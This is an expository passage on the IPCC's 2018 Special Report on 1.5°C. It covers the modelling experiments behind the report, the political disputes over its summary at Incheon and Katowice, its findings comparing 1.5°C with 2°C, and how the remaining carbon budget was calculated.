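One large effort was HAPPI, short for "Half a degree Additional warming, Prognosis and Projected Impacts". A group led by Daniel Mitchell, then at the University of Oxford, designed it with the IPCC's report in mind. Ordinary climate-model experiments simulate how much the world warms as greenhouse gases rise along a given path through the century. They are poorly suited to comparing 1.5°C with 2°C, because models differ in how much warming they produce for the same path and natural variation in the weather can easily hide the effect of half a degree.

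HAPPI started from the temperature instead. Modelling teams simulated three separate decades:

- the recent past, 2006 to 2015
- a similar decade in a world 1.5°C warmer than before industry
- a similar decade in a world 2°C warmer

The teams simulated only the atmosphere and land, and supplied the sea temperatures as inputs. For the 1.5°C world, they took these temperatures from an existing low-emissions scenario in which warming was about 1.5°C at the end of the century. For the 2°C world, they blended that scenario with a somewhat higher one. Each team then ran each decade more than fifty times with slightly different starting conditions, so that each run had different weather in the same climate.

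Repeating the runs many times shows how often rare events occur. A heatwave that strikes once in twenty years on average has at most an even chance of appearing in a single ten-year run, so comparing one run at 1.5°C with one at 2°C would reveal almost nothing. Fifty runs add up to 500 years of weather, in which about 25 such heatwaves should occur. If the 2°C runs contain 50, the extra half-degree has probably doubled the risk.

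Because the HAPPI teams fixed the sea temperatures in advance, the oceans could not respond to the atmosphere, and a decade is far too short to show ice sheets melting. HAPPI therefore gave the authors a good deal of evidence about heat and heavy rain, but very little about the sea-level rise that most concerned the islands. It also did not examine how the world might limit warming to 1.5°C.

A different group of researchers studied that question using integrated assessment models, which combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate. Scientists label standard scenarios by the extra heat that human activity traps by 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The lowest standard scenario had been 2.6. After the Paris Agreement, six modelling teams tried to produce scenarios that reached 1.9, low enough to bring warming back below 1.5°C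 by the end of the century. They published their results in March 2018.

The authors could use only papers submitted to a journal by 1 November 2017 and accepted by 15 May 2018. A team that began work after the Nairobi decision had only about eighteen months to find money, run its models and write up the results.

The final draft cited more than 6,000 references, and the volume of new research surprised the authors, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported from Incheon. But most of those references were not studies of 1.5°C, and the new research was sparse on some topics. The projected losses in species' ranges relied on a single recent study, and the projected fall in fish catches on one global model. The authors interpolated the share of land where one type of ecosystem would turn into another at 1.5°C, because the underlying analysis compared 1°C with 2°C. They had too little research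 on mountains, tropical forests or the cost of adapting to rising seas to say much about them.

The request therefore prompted much of the research that the report went on to assess. A heatwave study is no less sound for having been written to meet a November deadline. But nobody organised a comparable effort on 1.7°C, so by asking about 1.5°C, governments influenced what scientists knew most about two years later.

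### Eighteen months of writing

The IPCC received 560 nominations for authors and chose 86 authors and review editors from 39 countries, according to its *Global Warming of 1.5 °C*. IPCC leaders counted 91 authors by October 2018, so a few presumably joined later. Another 133 people contributed shorter pieces of text. For the first time, all three working groups wrote a single report, so climate physicists had to agree on wording with economists and specialists in poverty. They finished eighteen months after the lead authors first met.

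Experts reviewed the first draft between July and September 2017, before the deadline for submitting new papers, so the chapters under review relied partly on unpublished research. Experts and governments reviewed the second draft in January and February 2018, and governments commented on the Summary for Policymakers again that summer. Reviewers submitted about 42,000 comments across all the drafts, more than 450 per author.

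Comments on this scale give outsiders a real chance to catch errors, but they also leave the authors with thousands of small choices about what to add, cut or move to the front. Livingston argues that such choices are never neutral, because authors decide which findings reach policymakers and how to answer governments' requests. Her argument applies to any assessment, but especially to this one, because the authors had little time and had to compress the work of three disciplines into a summary of a few pages.

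### Incheon, October 2018

The delegates who gathered in South Korea to approve the summary had spent the summer reviewing a draft dated 4 June. The authors had since revised it in response to more than 3,600 government comments and released the new version the day before the session opened. Saudi Arabia, supported by India, Egypt, Bolivia and others, complained that its delegation had wasted its effort on the old draft. The authors agreed to work from a version that showed every change.

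Saudi Arabia then asked for a general paragraph in the introduction about gaps in the research. Saint Lucia objected, pointing to the 6,000 studies, and the European Union said that such a disclaimer would be unusual. Skea proposed to say in a single sentence that the chapters identified gaps section by section, and nearly everyone could accept that.

Governments also disagreed again about comparing temperatures. Egypt and Zimbabwe argued that the report was meant to assess 1.5°C and that the summary dwelt too much on the difference from 2°C. Their reading of the invitation was reasonable, but the Bangkok outline plainly called for the comparison. In some cases the authors could estimate only the difference. They had no robust figure for how many people rising seas would put at risk at either temperature, but could say that the number would be up to 10 million lower at 1.5°C. India remarked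 that policymakers would find this hard to grasp.

Haiti, supported by several other Caribbean states, opposed a reference to the "benefits" of keeping to 1.5°C because it thought the word might confuse policymakers. The islands had campaigned for the limit for a decade, but they did not want anyone to think that life at 1.5°C would be good. The authors changed the word to "impacts".

The June draft had included a passage on how steeply coal use falls in pathways that meet the limit. The authors had dropped it from the new draft, and Germany, France and Grenada were among those who wanted it back. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan, Estonia and the United States opposed singling out one fossil fuel. The final text includes the information on coal, along with gas, renewables, nuclear power and fossil fuels with carbon capture. Delegates deleted two figures from a paragraph on investment: a projected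 fall of about 25% over two decades in spending on extracting and converting fossil fuels, and a projected doubling of spending on low-carbon energy and efficiency.

Saudi Arabia also got a new paragraph on costs. The summary reports that the marginal cost of cutting emissions (the cost of the last and most expensive tonne) is three to four times higher for 1.5°C than for 2°C. Several countries wanted the text to explain that a high marginal cost does not necessarily mean a high total cost, but the final version only mentions the distinction. The figure is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily misunderstand it, which shows how a summary can favour one side without containing a false or prescriptive sentence.

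### The argument over national pledges

The longest fight was over a sentence in the draft summary that most people outside the room would have thought uncontroversial. It referred to the gap between countries' current pledges to cut emissions and a 1.5°C limit. Each country submits such a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, under the Paris Agreement.

On the last Friday, Saudi Arabia, supported by Egypt, asked the authors to remove the reference to the pledges. They argued that the pledges were only potential commitments, that some depended on foreign support, and that the subject was outside the report's mandate and outline. Saudi Arabia added that mentioning the pledges was policy prescriptive. The Netherlands and many others replied that it was policy-relevant, which the IPCC's rules allow. The European Union argued that the outline already required the authors to assess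 the pace of change against the pace needed for 1.5°C.

Saudi Arabia's claim about the mandate was the stronger of its two arguments. The outline does not mention pledges, and Canada had asked for them to be left out. But in the Paris decision, governments had compared the pledges with the 2°C limit and left the figure for 1.5°C to the special report. Given that request, it would have been strange to assess "related" emissions pathways without comparing the pledges with 1.5°C.

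The charge that the report was prescriptive was weak. "These pledges would not limit warming to 1.5°C" is a conditional finding, and someone who considers 1.5°C a foolish goal can still accept it. The finding embarrasses governments because they promised to pursue that goal.

A small group worked on the wording into the night. The authors offered a description of the pledges that avoided the official term, but two countries rejected it because it still mentioned ambitions submitted under the Paris Agreement, which made the subject obvious. On Saturday, Skea brought a version of this text to the full session. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Ecuador objected to mentioning the Paris Agreement, while France, Belgium, Grenada, the Marshall Islands and Saint Kitts and Nevis wanted the pledges named explicitly.

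When the delegates could not reach consensus, Skea turned to the IPCC's procedure for recording dissent. He judged that most of them supported the compromise, and proposed accepting it and noting the Saudi and Egyptian objections in the report of the meeting. Exhausted delegates consulted rulebooks they had never opened before. The summary now refers to "nationally stated mitigation ambitions as submitted under the Paris Agreement", and the finding is at least as blunt as before. Emissions in line with those ambitions would not limit warming to 1.5°C, even if countries made very challenging cuts after 2030.

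Saudi Arabia and Egypt therefore removed a term but left the finding intact. The summary had to match the chapters, which probably helped, because the authors could change how they described the pledges but had no scientific grounds for changing their combined effect. Findings can also disappear from the summary when fewer governments are willing to defend them, as the investment figures did.

At the end of the session, Saudi Arabia declared its "substantial disagreement" with the chapters' references to pledges and the summary's references to the Paris Agreement. The United States, which then intended to leave the Agreement, said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. The IPCC's chair, Hoesung Lee, promised to include their statements in the record and closed the meeting at 3:41 on Saturday afternoon.

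### "Welcome" or "note"

Two months later, in December 2018, the report went to the climate convention's yearly conference, which had requested it. The conference, COP24 in Katowice, Poland, had to agree on a sentence acknowledging the report. The chair of the convention's scientific advisory body drafted one in neutral language. The Maldives, speaking for AOSIS, proposed that the conference "welcome" the report instead, and almost all of the nearly 200 countries present agreed.

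The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused and said they would only "note" the report. REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), which published their statements, pointed out that the four included the world's three largest oil producers. Rappler reported that an American delegate repeated the position from Incheon that signing off on the summary "doesn't imply endorsement of the specific findings".

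Delegates understand "welcomes" as approval, whereas the UN General Assembly stated in 2001 that "takes note of" implies neither approval nor disapproval. Neither term would have obliged any country to cut emissions, but the NZ Herald explained that welcoming the report would have made it the benchmark for future action. Negotiators could then have cited its figures in later talks as ones they had all accepted, and a country with a weak pledge would have had to justify it against those figures.

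A State Department spokesman said the United States would note the report and thank the scientists, but would not welcome it, "as that would denote endorsement", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*.

The American position was consistent. A government can agree that a summary fairly reflects the research, which is all that IPCC approval requires, without agreeing to base its policy on it. But welcoming the report may not have required more than that either. Governments routinely welcome reports without being willing to defend every sentence, and these four belonged to the convention whose parties had requested this one. Refusing the usual courtesy was itself a political signal, and the dispute probably brought the report more attention than a sentence welcoming it would have.

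Because the convention works by consensus, four countries were enough to block the change. Small island states and others would not accept the weaker wording, so the advisory body ended its session without a conclusion on the report, and the matter passed to the next session. In the conference's final decision, ministers partly resolved the problem by welcoming the report's "timely completion", which committed nobody to its contents, and inviting countries to use the information in their discussions.

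Negotiators ended their discussion of the report in Bonn in June 2019. They expressed "appreciation and gratitude" to the IPCC for responding to the invitation and took no further action on the report. This was close in substance to what the State Department had offered in Katowice six months earlier.

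## What the report found at 1.5°C and at 2°C

The report found with high confidence that the risks to people and nature are higher at 1.5°C of warming than they are today, and higher again at 2°C. It was much harder to estimate how much the risks differ between 1.5°C and 2°C.

Most of the evidence is in the report's third chapter, by Hoegh-Guldberg, Jacob and colleagues (2019). The approved Summary for Policymakers condenses its more than 100 pages into about thirty short paragraphs, which include these comparisons:

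| Effect | At 1.5°C | At 2°C | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme hot days in the mid-latitudes | Up to about 3°C hotter | About 4°C hotter | High |
| Sea-level rise by 2100, from 1986–2005 | 0.26–0.77 m | About 0.1 m more | Medium |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | One per century | At least one per decade | High that they are much rarer at 1.5°C |
| Further decline of coral reefs | 70–90% | More than 99% | High at 1.5°C, very high at 2°C |
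| Species losing over half their range | 6% of insects, 8% of plants, 4% of vertebrates | 18% of insects, 16% of plants, 8% of vertebrates | Medium |
| Fall in the yearly marine fish catch | About 1.5 million tonnes | More than 3 million tonnes | Medium |

For several effects on people, the summary gives only how much smaller they would be at 1.5°C than at 2°C. Rising seas would threaten up to 10 million fewer people. The share of the world's population facing more water stress because of climate change might be up to 50% smaller. By 2050, up to several hundred million fewer people would be both exposed to climate risks and susceptible to poverty. The IPCC had medium confidence in all of these figures.

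### Comparing two worlds half a degree apart

In 2018 the world had warmed by about 1°C, so nobody could measure the effects of 1.5°C directly. The Special Report on 1.5°C relied mainly on time sampling, which uses the many simulations that climate modellers had run for earlier IPCC reports. In these simulations, greenhouse gases keep rising and the world passes through 1.5°C and 2°C on its way to higher temperatures. Researchers find the years in which each simulation reaches the two levels and compare the climate in those periods.

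Climate models warm at different speeds. One might reach 1.5°C in 2028 and 2°C in 2043, while a slower one gets there in 2035 and 2055. Researchers therefore compare models at the same level of warming, using the decade around the date each model reaches it. For their main maps, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues used 26 models and marked a change as robust where at least 18 agreed on its direction, even if they disagreed about its size.

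Time sampling looks at a world passing through 1.5°C, so it cannot show what happens if warming stops there. This hardly matters for hot days and heavy rain, since studies of worlds where warming had levelled off gave nearly the same results. It matters more for average rainfall and a great deal for sea level, because oceans and ice sheets take centuries or longer to adjust to warmer air.

Dedicated experiments such as HAPPI avoid part of the problem because they compare two worlds in which warming has levelled off, but they cannot be used to compare sea level. HAPPI and time sampling gave similar results for extreme heat, which is a good reason to trust both sets of results.

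Researchers can also study half a degree of warming that has already happened. Schleussner and colleagues (2017) compared 1991–2010 with 1960–1979, when the world was about half a degree cooler. On a quarter of the world's land, the hottest day of the year had become more than 1°C hotter. On half the land, warm spells had grown by more than six days.

These observed changes in weather show that half a degree of warming is large enough to notice. But natural variation may explain part of any trend over a few decades, and the next half-degree may have different effects from the last. If an ice sheet becomes unstable at a particular temperature, there may be little sign of it in records from cooler years.

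Researchers estimate effects on harvests, rivers or wildlife by feeding the output of climate models into impact models. They first correct known errors in the climate data and convert it from a coarse global grid to a local scale, and either step can distort the result. The impact models add errors of their own. In crop projections, most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement among the crop models.

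All these methods compare temperatures, not policies. An emissions scenario designed to keep warming to 1.5°C typically has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding that limit, and most such scenarios overshoot it for a while. A few decades at 1.8°C followed by a return to 1.5°C would do more damage than levelling off at 1.5°C, and some of that damage, such as the loss of an ecosystem, could be permanent. The chapter therefore concludes, with high confidence, that there is no single "1.5°C warmer world".

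### Hot days and heavy rain

The evidence is strongest for heat. In the mid-latitudes, the most extreme hot days warm about twice as much as the global average. Land warms faster than the sea, and drying soils cool the air less because they have less water to evaporate. The effect is largest in places such as southern Europe, central North America and southern Africa. The coldest nights in high latitudes warm by about 4.5°C at 1.5°C of global warming and about 6°C at 2°C, partly because melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight.

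Hot days warm less in the tropics, but the number of unusually hot days rises most there. Tropical temperatures vary little from year to year, so a small rise takes them outside the familiar range. In all regions, the rarest heat events increase fastest. Coumou and Robinson (2013) found that at 1.5°C about a fifth of the world's land, mostly in low latitudes, would have highly unusual monthly temperatures during the northern summer. At 2°C, that area would nearly double.

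The difference in heavy rain between 1.5°C and 2°C is generally small, and models often give conflicting results for any one place. Over the world as a whole, there is more heavy rain at 2°C (medium confidence). The increase is clearest in the far north, high mountains, eastern Asia and eastern North America.

For drought, the report found a clear difference in only two regions, the Mediterranean and southern Africa, and with only medium confidence. Around the Mediterranean, runoff from the land into rivers falls by about 9% at 1.5°C and 17% at 2°C, though the likely ranges, 4.5–15.5% and 8–25%, overlap considerably. Some rivers show almost no difference. In the Yiluo catchment in northern China, projected runoff falls by 22% at 1.5°C and 21% at 2°C.

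Only two studies had directly compared tropical cyclones at 1.5°C and 2°C. They suggested slightly fewer storms at 2°C but more of the most intense ones, a finding to which the report gave low confidence. The report found no studies comparing monsoon rainfall at the two temperatures. It expected the Atlantic circulation that carries heat northwards to weaken this century, but found no evidence that the amount of weakening would differ significantly between 1.5°C and 2°C. These gaps in the evidence do not show that the extra half degree would be harmless.

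### Sea level and ice

The projected range for sea-level rise by 2100 is 0.26 to 0.77 metres at 1.5°C, and the chapter's range for 2°C is 0.35 to 0.93 metres. Although these ranges mostly overlap, the IPCC gave the difference between them as about 0.1 metres, with a range of only 0.04 to 0.16. The range for the difference is narrower because much of the uncertainty affects both projections in the same way. For example, if Antarctic ice is more fragile than a model assumes, the sea will be higher at either temperature.

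The difference in sea-level rise is less certain than the summary suggests. In one place, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues widen the range to between zero and 0.2 metres, which allows for no difference by 2100. They had only medium confidence in the figure, mainly because of doubts about how the models represented Antarctica.

Sea level would rise only ten centimetres more by 2100 at 2°C than at 1.5°C, because the sea responds slowly to warming. Mountain glaciers would add 54–97 millimetres by 2100 at 1.5°C and 63–112 millimetres at 2°C. These amounts are similar because the glaciers are still reacting mainly to warming that has already happened.

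Even the small difference in sea level may matter for low islands. Vitousek and colleagues (2017) found that a rise of 10 to 20 centimetres could double the frequency of flooding in places where extreme water levels vary little, such as tropical islands. Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) found that keeping to 1.5°C would reduce the frequency of severe floods most in Europe and the eastern United States, and less in small island states. The chapter reported both findings without resolving the disagreement.

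The choice between 1.5°C and 2°C matters far more for sea level after 2100 than before. At around 1.5°C to 2°C of warming, parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could become unstable and the loss of Greenland's ice could become irreversible (medium confidence). Either could raise sea level by several metres over hundreds or thousands of years. In the last warm period between ice ages, about 129,000 to 116,000 years ago, the sea was 6 to 9 metres higher than now, though the world was at most about 1°C warmer than in pre-industrial times.

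Later work has narrowed the estimate of sea-level rise for this century, but its long-term outlook is worse. In its sixth assessment, in 2021, the IPCC projected a likely rise of 0.28–0.55 metres by 2100 in its lowest emissions scenario, which ends the century at about 1.4°C. For a scenario that ends at about 1.8°C, the likely range was 0.32–0.62 metres. Both ranges are relative to 1995–2014, so they are not exactly comparable with the 2018 figures.

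Stokes, Bamber and colleagues (2025), in *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, concluded that even sustained warming of 1.2°C would probably raise sea level by several metres over the coming centuries. Their estimate is a scientific finding, but calling the warming "too high" also depends on a view about how much coastline loss is acceptable.

Arctic sea ice responds much faster. It floats, so its loss barely affects sea level, but it supports polar wildlife and the people who hunt and fish there. Researchers call a summer ice-free when the ice covers less than a million square kilometres. Most climate models lose ice more slowly than the real Arctic has, so researchers adjusted the results to match observations. In one study, the chance of an ice-free summer in any given year at 2°C ranged from 10% to over 99%, depending on which observations the researchers used for the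 adjustment.

The estimates of one ice-free Arctic summer per century at 1.5°C and at least one per decade at 2°C are rough. The chapter gives medium confidence to the finding that such summers would be substantially more likely at 2°C, while the approved summary gives it high confidence. Sea ice would also return within decades if temperatures fell, unlike an ice sheet or an extinct species.

### Species and fisheries

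The figures on species come from Warren and colleagues (2018), who studied 19,848 insects, 12,429 vertebrates and 73,224 plants. For each species, they worked out what climate it lives in and how much of its range would still have such a climate at each level of warming. At 2°C, 18% of the insects (uncertainty range 6–35%) would lose more than half of their range, compared with 6% (1–18%) at 1.5°C. The shares of plants and vertebrates that would lose this much are roughly half as large at 1.5°C as at 2°C.

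These estimates assume that species can move as the climate shifts. If farmland, cities or mountains stop them, the share of insects losing half their range at 1.5°C rises from 6% to 10%. The study leaves out extreme weather and how species depend on each other, so it doesn't account for insects that might keep a suitable climate but lose the plants they feed on.

A species can lose half its range without going extinct. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues found no research that directly estimated how many more species warming would commit to global extinction at 2°C than at 1.5°C. They inferred a higher risk at 2°C because more species would lose over 90% of their range.

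Whole ecosystems would change too, for example from forest to grassland. Models projected this for 4% of the world's land at 1°C and 13% at 2°C, and the chapter estimated about 6.5% at 1.5°C by interpolation. The chapter's executive summary gives 4% for 1.5°C, apparently by mistake, while the approved summary correctly gives it for 1°C.

The projected fall in the fish catch is a global total that combines regional losses and gains. Tropical fisheries lose as the water warms and reefs decline. Some fisheries in the far north may gain for a time, because retreating ice lets in more light and fish move towards the poles. Most people who fish from small boats in the tropics would not benefit from those gains.

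### How many people

An estimate of the number of people at risk depends on the climate, population size, where people live and what they can afford. Researchers can hold the last three constant or make assumptions about how they will change.

The simplest way to estimate how many people warming would affect is to apply a future climate to a present population. Gerten and colleagues (2013) did this for water scarcity, using the population of 2000. They found that an additional 8% of people would face new or worse scarcity at 2°C, and a little over half as many at 1.5°C. Because only the climate changes, the whole difference is due to the extra warming. The estimate is a poor forecast, though, because the population in 2050 will differ from that of 2000.

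Arnell and Lloyd-Hughes (2014) also let the population change, using five standard storylines about population and economic growth called shared socio-economic pathways. Limiting warming to about 1.5°C would spare between 184 and 270 million people an increase in water scarcity in 2050, depending on the storyline. But the number of people affected varied more between storylines than between 1.5°C and 2°C.

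The summary's sea-level figure of "up to 10 million" is based on the 2010 population and on the assumption that nobody builds sea walls or moves away. Under these assumptions, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues estimate that 31–69 million people would be exposed to flooding in 2100 at 1.5°C of warming, and 32–79 million at 2°C. The summary's figure is close to the difference between the upper ends of these ranges; the lower ends differ by only about a million.

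In a different calculation, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) assumed that sea defences stay as they are today. They estimated that if warming levels off at 1.5°C, about 63 million people a year would be at risk of flooding in 2100 and about 138 million in 2300. The number grows because the sea keeps rising long after the air has stopped warming.

Dosio and colleagues (2018) estimated that about 14% of the world's population would face a severe heatwave at least once every five years at 1.5°C, and about 37% at 2°C. The difference is about 1.7 billion people, the largest of the figures for people affected. The estimate doesn't account for wealth, so it counts a person with air conditioning the same as a labourer who works outdoors. The IPCC had high confidence in the increase in heat itself, but only medium confidence in these numbers, because Dosio and colleagues did not account for changes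 in vulnerability.

Kinoshita and colleagues (2018) found that going from 1.5°C to 2°C of warming would raise potential deaths from river floods by 5.7% if nobody adapted, but potential economic losses by 0.9%. The study also found that social and economic changes contributed more to future flood damage than the extra warming did.

The poverty figure, up to several hundred million people by 2050, is the easiest to misread. It covers people who are both exposed to climate risks and susceptible to poverty, not people whom the extra half-degree would make poor. It also depends heavily on development, because if few people are still close to poverty in 2050, few can be in this group at either temperature.

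### From dying corals to a sentence in the summary

Corals are animals that get much of their food from algae living inside them. When the water becomes too warm, the corals expel the algae and turn white. They can recover from this bleaching if the water soon cools, but often starve if it does not.

The coral finding starts from temperature measurements and reef surveys. Four to six weeks of water 1°C above the normal summer maximum is enough to cause mass coral bleaching and death. Over about thirty years, pollution, storms, overfishing, coastal development and, more recently, heat had roughly halved the world's coral reefs. Between 2016 and 2018, some large reef systems, including Australia's Great Barrier Reef, lost as much as half of their shallow-water corals.

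Researchers use modelled sea temperatures to estimate how often the water at the world's reefs would be hot enough to bleach the corals. If bleaching returns before the corals can recover, the reef deteriorates. Schleussner and colleagues (2016), one of the studies behind the finding, projected that in a 1.5°C scenario about 90% of reefs would be at risk of severe degradation in 2050 and about 70% in 2100. At 2°C, virtually all reefs would be at risk.

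The same study assumed that corals could adapt to an extra 0.4°C per decade and recover from mass bleaching in five years. Nobody has documented adaptation at that speed, and recovery from mass deaths usually takes more than fifteen years. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues therefore regarded the projections as highly conservative, meaning that real losses could well be larger.

The chapter's section on corals combines several studies and the recent bleaching into one statement, that 70–90% of today's "reef-building corals" would be lost at 1.5°C and 99% at 2°C. The executive summary states with very high confidence that 70–90% of today's reefs "will disappear" at 1.5°C. These claims differ from each other and from the model result, because a reef at risk of severe degradation has not yet died, and a reef that has lost most of its coral may still exist as a structure.

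Moving from "at risk" to "lost" was a scientific judgement, which the authors could defend by pointing to the models' optimistic assumptions. Ove Hoegh-Guldberg, one of the chapter's coordinators, had predicted in 1999 that mass bleaching would come in consecutive years, and wrote several of the works the chapter cites. This is normal for the IPCC, which chooses authors for their expertise, but it means that some of them assess their own research.

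In the approved summary, which is more cautious, reefs "are projected to decline by a further 70–90%" at 1.5°C, with high confidence instead of very high. Losses at 2°C exceed 99%, with very high confidence. "Further" means the decline applies to the coral that remains, so if half has already gone, losing 70–90% of the rest leaves 5–15% of the original amount. When the IPCC announced the report, it left out both "further" and the confidence terms.

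Observations could prove every statement so far wrong. For example, if the world has spent decades at 1.5°C by 2080 and half of today's coral is still alive, the coral projection will have been wrong, regardless of how much people value coral.

Assigning a risk level to the loss of coral requires a judgement about how severe that loss is. The chapter rates the risk to tropical reefs as "very high" from about 1.2°C, after revising an earlier expert group's ratings in light of recent bleaching. More surveys would show how much coral had died, but someone would still have to decide where "high" ends and "very high" begins. That depends on how much it matters that over a million species lose their habitat, or that a fishing village loses its income and the reef that absorbs about 97% of the energy of incoming waves. The IPCC leaves governments to decide whether saving the last 10–30% of today's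 coral justifies the cost of staying at 1.5°C.

The *Global Tipping Points Report* (2025), by an international group of scientists, put the tipping point for warm-water reefs, beyond which they die back on a large scale, at about 1.2°C, with a range of 1.0°C to 1.5°C. A chapter of the 2018 Special Report had already given a similar figure, projecting that reefs dominated by coral would be gone at 1.2°C or above. That is difficult to reconcile with 10–30% of corals surviving at 1.5°C, unless the survivors are too scattered to form a reef.

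### Where the risk levels change

The summary also contains a diagram in which the IPCC rates five broad "reasons for concern", again by expert judgement. Each has a vertical bar, with temperature rising from bottom to top. The bar changes from white to yellow, red and purple as the risk goes from undetectable to moderate, high and very high.

Two of the IPCC's five "reasons for concern" go up a full risk level between 1.5°C and 2°C, both with high confidence. The risk to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs and the Indigenous peoples of the Arctic, rises from high to very high. The risk that climate change will harm some groups disproportionately rises from moderate to high.

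Two other risks change level over a wider range of warming. The risk of damage to the world as a whole, in money and in nature, becomes high somewhere between 1.5°C and 2.5°C. The risk of large, abrupt events, such as the disintegration of an ice sheet, becomes high between 1°C and 2.5°C. The risk from extreme weather becomes high before 1.5°C, and the diagram shows it at the same level at 2°C.

The result roughly agrees with the expert dialogue's average of half a level per key risk, although the scientists in the dialogue rated a different list of risks. The diagram is more useful than the average because it shows which kinds of risk increase.

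Between the IPCC's fifth assessment and this report, four of the five ratings moved to lower temperatures. Very high risk to unique and threatened systems had previously begun at 2.6°C, and high risk of global damage at 3.6°C. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues attributed the changes to new evidence, including research on reefs, economic damage and the West Antarctic ice sheet. The rating for extreme weather hardly moved. They could not say at what temperature this risk would become very high, because they had found too little research on how well societies can adapt to extreme weather.

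## What the report said about staying within 1.5°C

In Paris, governments had also asked how emissions would have to fall for warming to stop at 1.5°C. To answer, the authors estimated how much more carbon dioxide the world could emit, then compared modelled futures that stay within that amount or exceed it for a while.

### The carbon budget

Warming rises roughly in step with total carbon dioxide emissions, so a temperature limit implies a limit on total emissions. Scientists call this limit the carbon budget, and the part not yet used is the remaining budget. By the end of 2017 people had emitted about 2,200 billion tonnes.

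Rogelj, Shindell and colleagues, in *Mitigation pathways compatible with 1.5°C in the context of sustainable development*, the report's second chapter, did not estimate the whole budget. They started from the warming that 1.5°C still allows and worked out how much carbon dioxide would cause it:

> remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other causes) ÷ warming per tonne of carbon dioxide

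The "other causes" are mainly gases such as methane and nitrous oxide, and the loss of pollution particles that cool the planet. Burning coal produces these particles along with carbon dioxide, so closing coal plants also removes some cooling.

For an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The world had warmed by 0.97°C by 2006–2015, which leaves 0.53°C.
2. Other causes would add about 0.15°C by the time carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, which leaves 0.38°C.
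3. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C, the middle of a likely range of 0.2–0.7°C. Dividing 0.38 by 0.45 gives about 840 billion tonnes.
4. That amount runs from the start of 2011, the middle of the reference decade. The world emitted about 290 billion tonnes from 2011 to 2017, so about 550 billion remained at the start of 2018.

The published figure is 580 billion tonnes, and rounding in the inputs is enough to explain the difference. The IPCC later added a term to this calculation for any warming that continues after emissions stop, and its central estimate of that warming was zero.

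In 2017 the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At that rate, the budget of 580 billion tonnes would last just under 14 years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, they would average half the 2017 rate and the budget would last about 28 years, which the report rounds to 30.

The result depends heavily on the chance of success the user wants, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. For a two-in-three chance, the calculation needs a value that the true response has only a one-in-three chance of exceeding, about 0.56°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes. Step 3 then gives 680 billion tonnes and step 4 leaves 390 billion, close to the published 420 billion.

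It also depends on how scientists measure the world's temperature. The calculation above uses air temperatures near the surface over both land and sea. The usual records of past warming combine air temperatures over land with water temperatures at sea, and they show 0.87°C of warming by 2006–2015 instead of 0.97°C. Starting from the lower figure leaves another 0.1°C of warming before reaching 1.5°C.

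| Chance of staying within 1.5°C | Remaining budget, air temperature everywhere | Remaining budget, air over land and water at sea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in three | 840 billion tonnes | 1,080 billion tonnes |
| One in two | 580 billion tonnes | 770 billion tonnes |
| Two in three | 420 billion tonnes | 570 billion tonnes |

The largest budget in the table is more than two and a half times the smallest, although all six are for the same limit and start on the same day. Science cannot settle which row to use, because people select the likelihood according to how much risk they want to avoid, as Rogelj and colleagues put it. Chris Field had made the same point about judgements of danger to negotiators in Bonn. The choice of column is more technical, but governments had not made it either when they wrote 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement.

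Uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C by 400 billion tonnes of CO2. Uncertainty about past warming could change it by 250 billion tonnes in either direction, as could how far countries cut methane and other gases. Emissions from thawing permafrost and from wetlands could reduce it by another 100 billion tonnes by 2100. These figures cannot simply be added together, but the Special Report on 1.5°C puts the overall uncertainty at 50% or more.

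The uncertainty is so large because the world has already used most of the budget. An error of 0.1°C is small compared with the warming since the nineteenth century, but it is about a quarter of the 0.38°C left in step 2. Carbon Brief calculated in *Why the IPCC 1.5C report expanded the carbon budget* that the IPCC's previous assessment would have left only about 120 billion tonnes from 2018 for a two-in-three chance, or three years of emissions. The new figure was 420 billion, mostly because it was based on observed warming rather than warming simulated by models.

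The budget is too uncertain to show exactly when it will run out, but it is good enough to test the pledges that countries had made under the Paris Agreement. If countries kept them, the world would emit 400–560 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2018 and 2030. That would use 70–95% of the budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, and 95–130% of the budget for a two-in-three chance. The world would still be emitting about 40 billion tonnes a year in 2030.

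### How a model uses a limit

To work out how the world could keep to a carbon budget, the report relied on integrated assessment models. A modelling team enters assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of each technology, along with the climate limit, which can be expressed, for example, as a cap on how much extra heat the planet traps in 2100. The model typically puts a price on greenhouse gas emissions that is high enough to change energy and land use until the world meets the limit. It looks for the cheapest way to do this among the options the team has included.

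These models therefore cannot show whether 1.5°C is a good limit, because the limit is one of their inputs. Most of them also leave out the damage from climate change, so if a coastal city would flood at 2°C but not at 1.5°C, that does not affect the result. Since a stricter limit cannot lower the cost of the cheapest solution, 1.5°C was bound to cost at least as much as 2°C in these models, and the only informative result is the size of the difference.

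Rogelj and colleagues distinguish features of the pathways that are "consistent" with 1.5°C from features that it requires. The two are easy to confuse. A technology may appear in every available pathway because it was cheap in the models and nobody tried to do without it. To show that the world needs it, researchers have to remove it and see whether the limit can still be met in the models. Burning crops for energy and burying the carbon dioxide seemed close to indispensable in earlier studies, but some models still met the limit when researchers excluded it.

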